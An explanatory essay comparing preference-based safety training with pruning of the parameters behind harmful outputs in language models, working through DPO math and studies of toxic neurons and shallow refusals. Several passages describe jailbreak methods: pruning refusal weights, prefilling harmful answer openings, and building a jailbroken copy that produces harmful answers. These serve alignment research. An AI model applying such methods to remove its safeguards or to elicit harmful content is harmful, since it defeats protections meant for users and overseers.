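# Pruning the parameters behind harmful outputs, compared with preference-based alignment

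## How preference training and pruning change a language model

Preference training and pruning are two ways to make a language model give fewer harmful answers. In preference training, developers collect judgements about which answers are better and adjust the model to make the better kind more likely. In pruning, they take a finished model, look for the parameters that help produce harmful answers, and set them to zero. Preference training is routine, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it among the requirements for a good model since late 2023. Pruning has long been used to shrink networks, but using it to remove a behaviour is fairly new.

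### The numbers inside a model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, the system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes the model as a stack of layers, each with two main components. The attention component lets the computation at one position in the text use information from other positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then projects the result into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects it back.

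Both components consist of weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Many current models have seven per layer, four for attention and three for the MLP. Each number is a parameter, or weight, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Training sets these numbers, and none is labelled as serving grammar, chemistry or insults. A "circuit" is a set of parameters that together carry out one identifiable part of a model's behaviour. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a given behaviour has its own circuit.

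A language model first learns its parameters in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a large body of text, much of it from the web. That text includes abuse and dangerous instructions, and the model can reproduce both. Pretraining alone also leaves the model poor at conversation. Lambert gives an example in which the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to list state governors, executive orders and calendar facts. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

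### Three kinds of further training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) all change the parameters by gradient steps. A loss function turns the model's performance on some examples into one number, lower for better. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. A gradient step moves every trainable parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

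$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. Developers repeat the step many times. The three methods differ in their data and in which outputs receive a low loss.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that later work followed. The team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained the model to predict each next token of those demonstrations. SFT therefore rewards resemblance to the demonstration, token by token. If the demonstration is a refusal, the model learns to produce the words of a refusal after similar requests.

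RLHF adds training on human comparisons of outputs. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, then used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts with a single number how much people would like an answer. The language model then wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored these answers without human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. As Lambert points out, RLHF judges whole responses and also gives the model evidence about what to avoid, which demonstrations alone do not provide. But the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training too hard for a high score makes the language model worse in ways the score doesn't measure. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

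DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. For safety training, the chosen answer can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall during training, the rejected answer's by more. He also reports that in most of the popular datasets for such training, a strong model rather than a human picks the chosen answer.

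These methods are now part of a longer training process that includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert writes that RLHF "shifts parameters to make good tokens more likely". None of these methods requires identifying which parameters produced the bad tokens.

### From smaller networks to changed behaviour

Pruning asks that question first. It multiplies each parameter by an entry in a mask $m$ that consists only of ones and zeros:

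$$\theta \leftarrow m \odot \theta$$

Pruning applies a mask to the model's parameters, in which a one leaves a parameter unchanged and a zero deletes it. A gradient step in preference training might move a weight from 0.80 to 0.7998, along with small changes to billions of others, whereas pruning would either leave that weight at 0.80 or set it to 0.

Pruning began as a way to compress networks without changing how they behave. Frankle and Carbin (2018), citing work going back to 1990, note in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruning can remove more than 90% of a trained network's parameters without harming its accuracy, which saves storage and energy. A common rule is to delete the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least.

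Pruning to remove a behaviour, rather than to shrink the model, deletes the parameters that matter a good deal for that behaviour and little for anything else. It requires a harmful set of examples, which shows the behaviour to remove, and a preservation set, which shows ordinary behaviour to protect. It also requires an attribution score, which estimates how much each parameter contributes to a given output. The same technique can also make a model less safe. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe attackers who prune the parts of a model that support its refusals. This is a form of jailbreak, which is any input or change that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

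Two studies from 2026 apply pruning to harmful answers, with opposite aims. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, propose it as a remedy in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*. They argue that SFT and RLHF encourage preferred responses without removing whatever produces the harmful ones, and that both need large datasets and a lot of computing power. Their method, beam pruning, compares activity inside the model during unsafe and safe answers and searches for a good sequence of cuts. They test it mainly on three sizes of Mistral model and on LLaVA, a Mistral-based model that also takes images, with further tests on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.

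In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei et al., 2026), Hadas Orgad of Harvard's Kempner Institute and colleagues at Harvard, Princeton, Cohere and the Technion use pruning to study models. They compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to one part of a brain shows what that part was needed for. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), scores parameters using gradients. They use Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 for the main experiments, and Mistral and OLMo 3 for particular questions. The paper's conclusion offers "insight rather than a deployable defense".

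Si and colleagues call Mistral an aligned model that still misbehaves, while Orgad and colleagues class Mistral-7B-Instruct as a model without explicit alignment training. This matters when comparing the two studies, because their main experiments start from different kinds of model.

### Winning tickets and unsafe tickets

Si and colleagues take their title and part of their reasoning from the lottery ticket hypothesis. Informally, the hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have performed as well if trained alone. Frankle and Carbin state it more exactly for a network that starts from random parameter values $\theta_0$ and reaches test accuracy $a$ after $j$ rounds of training. They propose that some mask $m$ keeps only a small share of the parameters and still lets the network, starting from $m \odot \theta_0$, reach at least accuracy $a$ in at most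 $j$ rounds.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" found these "winning tickets" by training a network, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the remaining weights to their original random values and training again. Repeating this over several rounds produced smaller tickets than pruning all at once. The tickets were 10–20% of the size of the full network, or less. With new random starting values, the same subnetwork learned more slowly and ended up less accurate, so a winning ticket depends on the luck of its starting values as well as on its connections.

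All of this work used small image classifiers, the largest with about 20 million weights. A 7B language model is about 350 times that size. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider the hypothesis well supported by experiments and theory in many papers. However, they list scalability as an open issue and criticize the field's lack of an agreed experimental setting.

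Si and colleagues extend the idea to harmful outputs. They hypothesise that unsafe behaviour from pretraining may remain in an aligned model as sparse subnetworks, or "unsafe tickets", which certain prompts can reactivate. Pruning these subnetworks leaves a "safety ticket" that keeps the model's general abilities.

The two hypotheses differ more than the shared word "ticket" suggests. Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis is about learning, and they test their tickets by training them from scratch. Si and colleagues start with a trained model and never reset or retrain its weights. Frankle and Carbin kept the ticket and discarded the rest of the network, whereas Si and colleagues discard the supposed unsafe ticket and keep the rest. Their "safety ticket" is nearly the whole model rather than a small subnetwork.

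Successful pruning can show only that the deleted parameters were necessary for much of the harmful output, in that model and on those tests. Orgad and colleagues say explicitly that their own method shows no more than this. The parameters they identify are not sufficient for harmful answers, and the model collapses if all the others are set to zero. Writing a harmful paragraph takes grammar, facts and the ability to follow an instruction, which harmless paragraphs also need. The unsafe ticket is therefore a hypothesis about how harmful behaviour is represented in a network, and neither study proves that a model's parameters divide into a harmful part and a harmless one.

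### Four measures

Whether pruning has worked depends on which measure is used. Two measures are based on answers to harmful requests, and two on answers to harmless ones.

The **unsafe rate** is the share of answers that a classifier marks as unsafe. Si and colleagues use Llama Guard 4, a model from Meta that checks answers against a list of hazard categories, but they don't count an answer as unsafe if it contains any phrase from a fixed list of refusal phrases. They report that the classifier catches 69% of unsafe content on Meta's own test set and has an 11% false-positive rate.

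The **harmfulness score** comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built because many earlier tests counted any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

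$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Souly and colleagues compared automated measures of harm with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while their own score, StrongREJECT, overstated it by 0.01. Orgad and colleagues use StrongREJECT as their main measure of harm.

**Over-refusal** is the refusal of a harmless request. Si and colleagues report it as the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refuses. **Utility** is performance on ordinary tasks. Si and colleagues have a judge model rate answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Orgad and colleagues use benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following, plus a judge's rating, so the two studies' utility figures can't be compared directly.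 Preference training can also reduce utility. Ouyang and colleagues found that their RLHF models got worse on some standard tasks, and called this an "alignment tax".

To illustrate the measures, suppose a user asks for a text message that will get an elderly neighbour to send him her bank PIN. One model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A second writes a finished message in the bank's tone, with a plausible reason to act quickly. The judge gives this message 5 for specificity and 4 for persuasiveness, which rescale to 1 and 0.75. A third model writes, "Dear bank the neighbour PIN is message of the of the send." Suppose another user then asks for a message warning the same neighbour never to share her PIN. The first model again refuses, the second writes a usable message, and the third produces gibberish.

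| Measure | Request | Refusal | Useful answer | Incoherent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | harmful | does not count | counts, if the classifier flags it | probably does not count |
| Harmfulness score | harmful | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Over-refusal | harmless | counts | does not count | does not count |
| Utility (judge's rating) | harmless | low | high | low |

The unsafe rate can miss harmful answers, which is not visible in the table. Si and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes the single word "illegal". If the second model had finished its scam message and added that sending it would be illegal, the answer would not have counted toward the unsafe rate, though StrongREJECT could still have scored it as harmful.

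The third model is the more serious worry when deleting parameters, because damage to a network can easily make it produce incoherent text. StrongREJECT gives this text a zero, the same perfect score as a refusal, and the model never over-refuses because it never refuses. Only the utility measure would show that the model is broken.

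## What preference training leaves in the network

The argument for pruning starts from the claim by Si and colleagues that SFT and RLHF do not explicitly remove the source of harmful answers. This is correct about the training objective, which does not require removal. Training could still remove the source, however, so evidence from inside trained models is needed to tell whether it remains. That evidence mostly supports Si and colleagues, though some of the most detailed work is on small models, and on swearing rather than dangerous instructions.

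### A loss made of output probabilities

DPO is the easiest method to check, because its whole objective fits in one formula. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability from the frozen copy of the starting model. Let $d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is how far training has moved the logarithm of an answer's probability. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* is then

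$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,[\,d(y_c) - d(y_r)\,]$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ grows as training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Developers fix the constant $\beta$ in advance, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The DPO loss depends on the parameters only through the probabilities the network gives to complete answers. Suppose two networks refuse to write scam messages, one because it has lost the circuit that could write them, and the other because a scam request leads to a refusal before its intact circuit has any effect. If both networks give the same probabilities to the answers in the training pairs, they have the same DPO loss. The same is true of SFT and RLHF, whose objectives also depend only on a model's outputs.

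Dashtbani and Dmitrienko find the neurons (single units inside an MLP) on which a model's refusals depend most, then switch them off a few at a time while preference training continues. By the end, all of those neurons are off and the model still refuses, using other parts of the network. They do this with four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The same kind of loss therefore produces much the same behaviour twice, with different parameters.

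The objective also defines an ideal end point, which DPO shares with RLHF. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for an answer, the best possible model satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal model under preference training is a reweighted copy of the starting model. A harmful answer with a low reward becomes rarer, perhaps too rare for anyone to see, but its probability stays above zero for any finite reward. The reweighting describes only outputs, so a network could come close to it either by dismantling a harmful circuit or by leaving the circuit unused.

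### How the pressure fades

The push on the parameters weakens as training succeeds. For one pair of answers, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair begins with a margin $m$ of 0, and therefore a factor of one half, because the model and its frozen copy are still identical.

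| Margin $m$ | Factor $\sigma(-m)$ | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 176% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.3% |

If $\beta$ is 0.1, a margin of 5 requires the bracket in the formula for $m$ to equal 50. If the refusal and the harmful answer are each 50 tokens long, training could get there by making each refusal token 1.22 times as probable (a rise of 0.2 in its logarithm) and each harmful token 0.45 times as probable (a fall of 0.8), since 50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.8 = 50. The harmful answer as a whole would then be about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times less probable than before, even though each of its tokens would keep nearly half its old probability. At this margin, the pair has little further effect on training.

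The margin sums the changes over all tokens, regardless of position. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the same $\beta$ multiplies every token's contribution. In the example, the loss would be identical if the entire fall of 40 came from the first few harmful tokens and the rest kept their old probabilities.

Experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* suggest that without the factor that weights each pair's gradient, training can make a language model degenerate. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that this factor becomes exponentially small for pairs with a large margin, so the pairs the model still gets wrong dominate the gradient. Those pairs change parameters that all the answers share, which can increase or decrease the margin of a pair the model already gets right. But a pair with a large margin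 no longer does much itself to remove whatever in the network could still produce its rejected answer.

### Toxic neurons that training left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for leftovers of this kind in GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019 with about 355 million parameters. They studied toxicity, meaning insults and obscenities. Their method relies on a way of breaking an MLP into its neurons. At each position in the text, the model carries a list of numbers $x$, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its response:

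$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $f$ a nonlinear function.

Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The tokens that the top vectors made more probable were mostly curses and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's state lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

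Lee and colleagues next applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic neurons responded less, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream so that it matched those neurons' key vectors less closely. Lee and colleagues describe this shift as an offset that bypasses the toxic neurons.

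Researchers tested the explanation by taking seven of the most toxic neurons in the trained model and multiplying their key vectors by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while the model's general fluency stayed the same. The model could therefore still produce toxic text after DPO. However, a tenfold increase is a large intervention, so the test shows what those neurons can do when strongly activated, but not how much of DPO's benefit came from reducing their activation.

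### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that quieting toxic neurons accounted for very little of the fall in toxicity after direct preference optimization (DPO). They took GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B before DPO and set the activations of each model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If quieting these neurons were the main mechanism, this change alone should have reproduced most of the fall in toxicity. It reproduced 24% of the fall in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

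The rest of the fall in toxicity came from small changes in activation across all the MLP neurons. A neuron whose value vector points in the toxic direction can lower toxicity when its activation falls, and one whose value vector points the opposite way can lower it when its activation rises. Yang and colleagues split both kinds by whether their activation was positive or negative before training, which gives four groups. In Llama, each group made up about a quarter of the neurons that lowered toxicity. The earlier explanation covered only one group, the toxic neurons with positive activation. Copying the post-DPO activations of all four groups into the original model lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. Almost half of the neurons shifted towards toxicity during DPO, but toxicity still fell because the helpful shifts outweighed the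 others.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues used no information from the DPO-trained model. They changed the activations of 55% of Llama's MLP neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of each neuron's value vector. Toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same score DPO had reached, but a measure of text quality dropped from 0.225 to 0.196.

The re-analysis corrects the account of where DPO acts but supports the older finding that the weights barely change, with cosine similarities for the value vectors again around 0.99. Yang and colleagues infer from how thinly the changes are spread that harmful abilities from pretraining are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance almost anywhere could expose them. They also warn that one probe direction may be too crude, because abuse, obscenity and hate speech could each have their own.

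This result is mixed for pruning. The toxic vectors remain after DPO, which fits Si and colleagues' claim, but quieting the most obviously toxic neurons did little to reduce toxic output. Setting those neurons to their post-DPO level is milder than zeroing them, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning would fail. It suggests that a neuron that seems to represent something harmful may not be the right one to remove.

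Continuing a rude sentence is also a different task from answering a dangerous request. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2026) provides evidence about dangerous requests by deleting parts of safety-trained chat models. Zeroing the 1.3% of units in Llama-2-7B-Chat that mattered most for safety and not for utility raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 10% to 66%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% raised it from 15.5% to 86.5%. Average scores on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.3 and 3.6 points, respectively. Zeroing weights can't give a model a new ability, so most of the ability to comply must have survived safety training. The experiment doesn't show whether that ability has its own circuit or shares one with harmless writing.

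### Refusals in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves later ones largely as they were. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and over 96% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For base Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A pretrained model already continues a refusal once it has begun, so safety training only has to supply the opening.

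Qi and colleagues also compared the safety-trained models with their base versions along the text of harmful answers. At each token they computed the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and found it much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Accordingly, when they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the trained models often continued it. The rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

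They trace this to the training data. Nobody writing SFT demonstrations would naturally write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. In RLHF, once the model's answers reliably open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful continuations left to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that lies in the gradient and applies to both SFT and DPO. In SFT, the push on a token's logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. An unexpected "I" at the start of a refusal, with $p = 0.05$, receives a push of 0.95, while a nearly certain "request" later in the sentence, with $p = 0.98$, receives 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove that late tokens contribute little at the start of training if the base model is almost certain of them. Their measurements on two Llama models fit this only loosely,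 because probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but to values around 0.5, which they defend as high for open-ended text. At $p = 0.5$ the push is still half its maximum, so the effect probably weakens training on later tokens without stopping it.

Other training designs also affect later parts of the answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence at later tokens and often made the model harder to jailbreak. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from doing preference training in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, its measure of suppression averaged 9.0 after staged training and 3.3 after standard DPO, so even the standard method had some effect that deep. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before committing to an answer,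 and finds that the changes from training spread across the assessment and peak near the decision. Shallow refusal is therefore common in current practice, but developers can reduce it without pruning.

### Evidence that training reaches further

Preference training can affect much of the network even when weight changes are small and refusals come early. Lee and colleagues found their offset spread over many layers. Li and Kim compared how a model's internal state changes when a harmful request is followed by a refusal or by a compliant opening. In safety-trained models, the state stayed closer to the original request when a refusal followed, and this pattern appeared in every layer, including the earliest. They say their view that safety training teaches a choice between fulfilling and refusing requires this result but is not proven by it.

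Some information about harm also persists in the model's internal state far into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of answers and examined the internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as they grew longer, so the information is present even when the model continues writing harmful text.

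The DPO loss doesn't rule out erasure, either. One of the two terms in its gradient lowers the probability of the rejected answer by changing the parameters that make that answer probable. If weakening a harmful circuit were the easiest way to lower the loss, training would weaken it. Lee and colleagues hypothesize that the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the changes small and scattered. A different penalty, more data or longer training might produce a different result. Orgad and colleagues find that preference training makes harmful generation easier to prune, which suggests that it changes more than surface behavior.

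Commercial models may not keep harmful abilities in the same form as the models in the toxicity experiments. Those experiments applied DPO directly to pretrained models, using one narrow kind of data, and GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards. Even within a single study, the result from GPT-2 didn't carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, where toxic neurons explained far less of DPO's effect. Commercial models are larger still and go through several stages of training.

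### Pruning starts from outputs too

Pruning removes parameters directly, but like preference training, it relies on the model's outputs to determine what to change. In beam pruning, a classifier labels the model's answers as safe or unsafe, and the search ranks possible cuts by how well the pruned model still predicts the safe answers and how badly it predicts the unsafe ones. Orgad and colleagues score parameters using the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which is the SFT loss applied to text that the model should not write. Both pruning methods depend on which answers the researchers collect, so, like preference training, they may miss a kind of harm that is absent from the examples.

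The effects of pruning and preference training can also look similar. Si and colleagues found that their pruned models could still recognise unsafe requests, and that probability had moved from unsafe completions to refusals, as would be expected after successful DPO.

DPO adjusted GPT-2's parameters but left its toxic vectors almost intact, and multiplying a few key vectors by ten was enough to bring the toxicity back. Pruning sets weights to zero, so multiplying them would not restore them. Other weights might still take over their function, as other neurons took over refusal in Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's models.

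## Collecting examples of harm and scoring each parameter

Before pruning, researchers need a harmful set, a preservation set and a way to compute attribution scores. Si et al. and Orgad et al. collect their examples differently and use different attribution scores, so their methods could pick different parameters even in the same model.

### Harmful answers from the model itself

To collect harmful answers from the model they want to prune, Si and colleagues send it a published set of unsafe prompts and record its answers. The prompts alone aren't enough, because the model may refuse many of them, and a refusal doesn't activate the parameters that produce harmful text. They label the answers with the same classifier and list of refusal phrases used to calculate the final unsafe rate, so any kind of harm that these fail to detect will be missing from both the pruning data and the test.

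To avoid a set full of near copies, Si and colleagues sort the answers into clusters by meaning. They use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers and gives texts of similar meaning similar numbers. They sort safe and unsafe answers separately, into 32 clusters each, and keep 32 representative answers of each kind, capped at 50 tokens each. The harmful set is therefore at most 1,600 tokens, or around 1,200 words.

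They varied the two settings one at a time and measured the unsafe rate after pruning. Their main results on Mistral-7B correspond to a test with 600 answers, so the last column below gives each rate as a count out of 600.

| Setting changed | Value | Unsafe rate | Unsafe answers in 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 25 tokens | 5.33% | 32 |
| | 50 tokens | 2.17% | 13 |
| | 100 tokens | 3.83% | 23 |
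| Clusters | 32 | 2.17% | 13 |
| | 64 | 2.50% | 15 |
| | 128 | 4.33% | 26 |
| | 256 | 7.00% | 42 |

The standard setting of 50 tokens and 32 clusters gave 13 unsafe answers in this ablation, 10 in another, and 7 in the main experiment. Si and colleagues don't explain the variation. If results for the same setting can vary by six answers, there is no real difference between 32 and 64 clusters, and the advantage of 50 tokens over 100 is uncertain. The results for 25 tokens and for 256 clusters are clearly worse.

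Si and colleagues suggest that 25 tokens give too little context for the harmful behaviour to show, and that 100 tokens bring in off-topic text. They attribute the poor result with 256 clusters to fragmentation. Each cluster contributes one answer whatever its size, so with many small clusters an odd answer counts as much as a typical one. The paper reports only the unsafe rate for these ablations, so we can't tell whether longer answers or more clusters would have protected useful abilities better.

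A large share of the safe examples could be refusals, because Si and colleagues name only unsafe prompts for this step. Comparing harmful answers with refusals would protect the parameters used for refusing, but not necessarily those used for writing code or translating. It would also help explain why the pruned Mistral-7B refuses more often, even when a request is harmless.

This way of collecting data works only if the model gives harmful answers often enough. Before pruning, Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 22.8% of the test prompts, and at that rate about 140 prompts yield 32 harmful answers. If a model gave a harmful answer to only one prompt in a thousand, collecting 32 would take about 32,000 prompts, and more if clustering is to select them from a larger set.

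### Harmful answers from a jailbroken copy

Orgad and colleagues mostly study models that refuse direct harmful requests, so they first make a copy and prune the weights that support refusals. They have the copy answer 512 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and use 412 of the answers for scoring and 100 for validation. Pretrained models don't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers give them the first 10 tokens of the jailbroken chat model's answer and let them continue.

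Orgad and colleagues' preservation set contains 412 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary tasks, with anything related to safety filtered out. The answers come from the dataset, not from the target model. In preliminary tests, 412 examples worked better than 128, and larger samples didn't meaningfully improve the results. When they later built harmful sets for single types of harm, they skipped any type with fewer than 50 examples, because smaller sets often damaged the model's utility. Si and colleagues used only 32 answers. Their method may tolerate a smaller set because it tests each cut on separate examples before accepting it.

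Developers normally wrap a conversation in a chat template, a set of markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Orgad and colleagues also found that scoring worked substantially better with plain text, for both the harmful and the preservation set. They suspect that the markers shift the score towards weights that process the template itself. The pruned model still has to answer inside the template, so the method relies on the same weights mattering in both formats.

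Anyone who follows this procedure ends up with a copy of the model that no longer refuses and a file of several hundred harmful answers, and has to keep both secure.

An example of one behaviour also exercises other abilities that the model uses to produce it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, pruned weights that support sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. Sycophancy fell and standard benchmark scores stayed largely intact, but the pruned models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. This suggests that the pruned weights help a model revise its answers regardless of who supplies the new information. Pruning based on harmful answers could carry a similar risk. Many harmful answers are step-by-step instructions, so pruning could also weaken the model's ability to write harmless instructions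 if the preservation set contains few of them.

### A gradient score with a sign

B-TAP estimates how much less probable a harmful answer would become without a given weight. For a prompt $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, Orgad and colleagues define the loss as

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

so a higher loss means a less probable harmful answer. The exact way to measure a weight's contribution would be to set it to zero, run the model again and compare the losses. For 8 billion weights and 412 examples, that would take over three trillion runs.

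The gradient gives an estimate for all the weights at once. Over a small step, a smooth function changes by about its slope times the length of the step. Setting a weight $w$ to zero is a step of $-w$, so

$$L(0) - L(w) \approx -w \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The B-TAP score is the product on the right without the minus sign, averaged over the examples:

$$I = w \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

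Deleting a weight with score $I$ should therefore change the loss by about $-I$. Orgad and colleagues adapted the score from SNIP, a criterion for shrinking networks.

Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.4. Because the gradient is negative, lowering the weight should raise the loss. The score is 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.20, so setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.20. That would multiply the harmful answer's probability by $e^{-0.20}$, or about 0.82. In a real model, almost every weight has a far smaller effect.

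| Weight | Gradient | Score | Estimated effect of deleting the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | harmful answer less probable |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.20 | harmful answer less probable |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | harmful answer more probable |
| 0.001 | −4 | −0.004 | almost none |

A negative score means the weight helps produce the harmful answer, whether the weight itself is positive or negative. The last row shows why the gradient alone isn't enough. A training step would change the weight in that row more than any other in the table, but the weight is already so close to zero that deleting it does almost nothing.

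Orgad and colleagues keep the sign when they score weights on harmful answers, because weights with a positive score suppress those answers. A score that ignored the sign would rank −0.20 and 0.20 equally, and the method would delete weights that suppress harmful answers along with weights that promote them. To switch off refusals in some experiments, they instead delete the weights with the most positive scores.

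For the preservation set, Orgad and colleagues use the absolute value of each score because they want to protect every weight that strongly influences ordinary answers. A positive score on the Alpaca examples would imply that deleting the weight improves those answers, but they consider the sign too noisy and hard to interpret to act on. In their tests, signed scores for harm combined with unsigned scores for preservation gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and keeping utility.

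The preservation score also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. Suppose a weight scores 0.3 on a translation task and −0.3 on an arithmetic task. Averaging first gives 0, which leaves the weight unprotected, while taking absolute values first gives 0.3. Orgad and colleagues compute the signed harm score from the gradient of the average loss, which gives the same result as averaging the scores of single examples. With absolute values, these two procedures can give different results.

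When the harmful examples are mixed, the signed average also favours weights that contribute to several kinds of harm. A weight that helps the model write malware but makes it less likely to produce hate speech can average out near zero, while one that contributes a little to every kind of harm gets a clearly negative score.

### When thousands of weights go at once

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps the same slope all the way from the weight's current value to zero, and that every other weight stays in place. A fuller formula for deleting a set $D$ of weights adds a second-order term:

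$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_{i \in D} w_i g_i + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in D} \sum_{j \in D} H_{ij} w_i w_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$, and $H_{ij}$ is how much that gradient changes when weight $j$ changes. B-TAP uses only the first sum.

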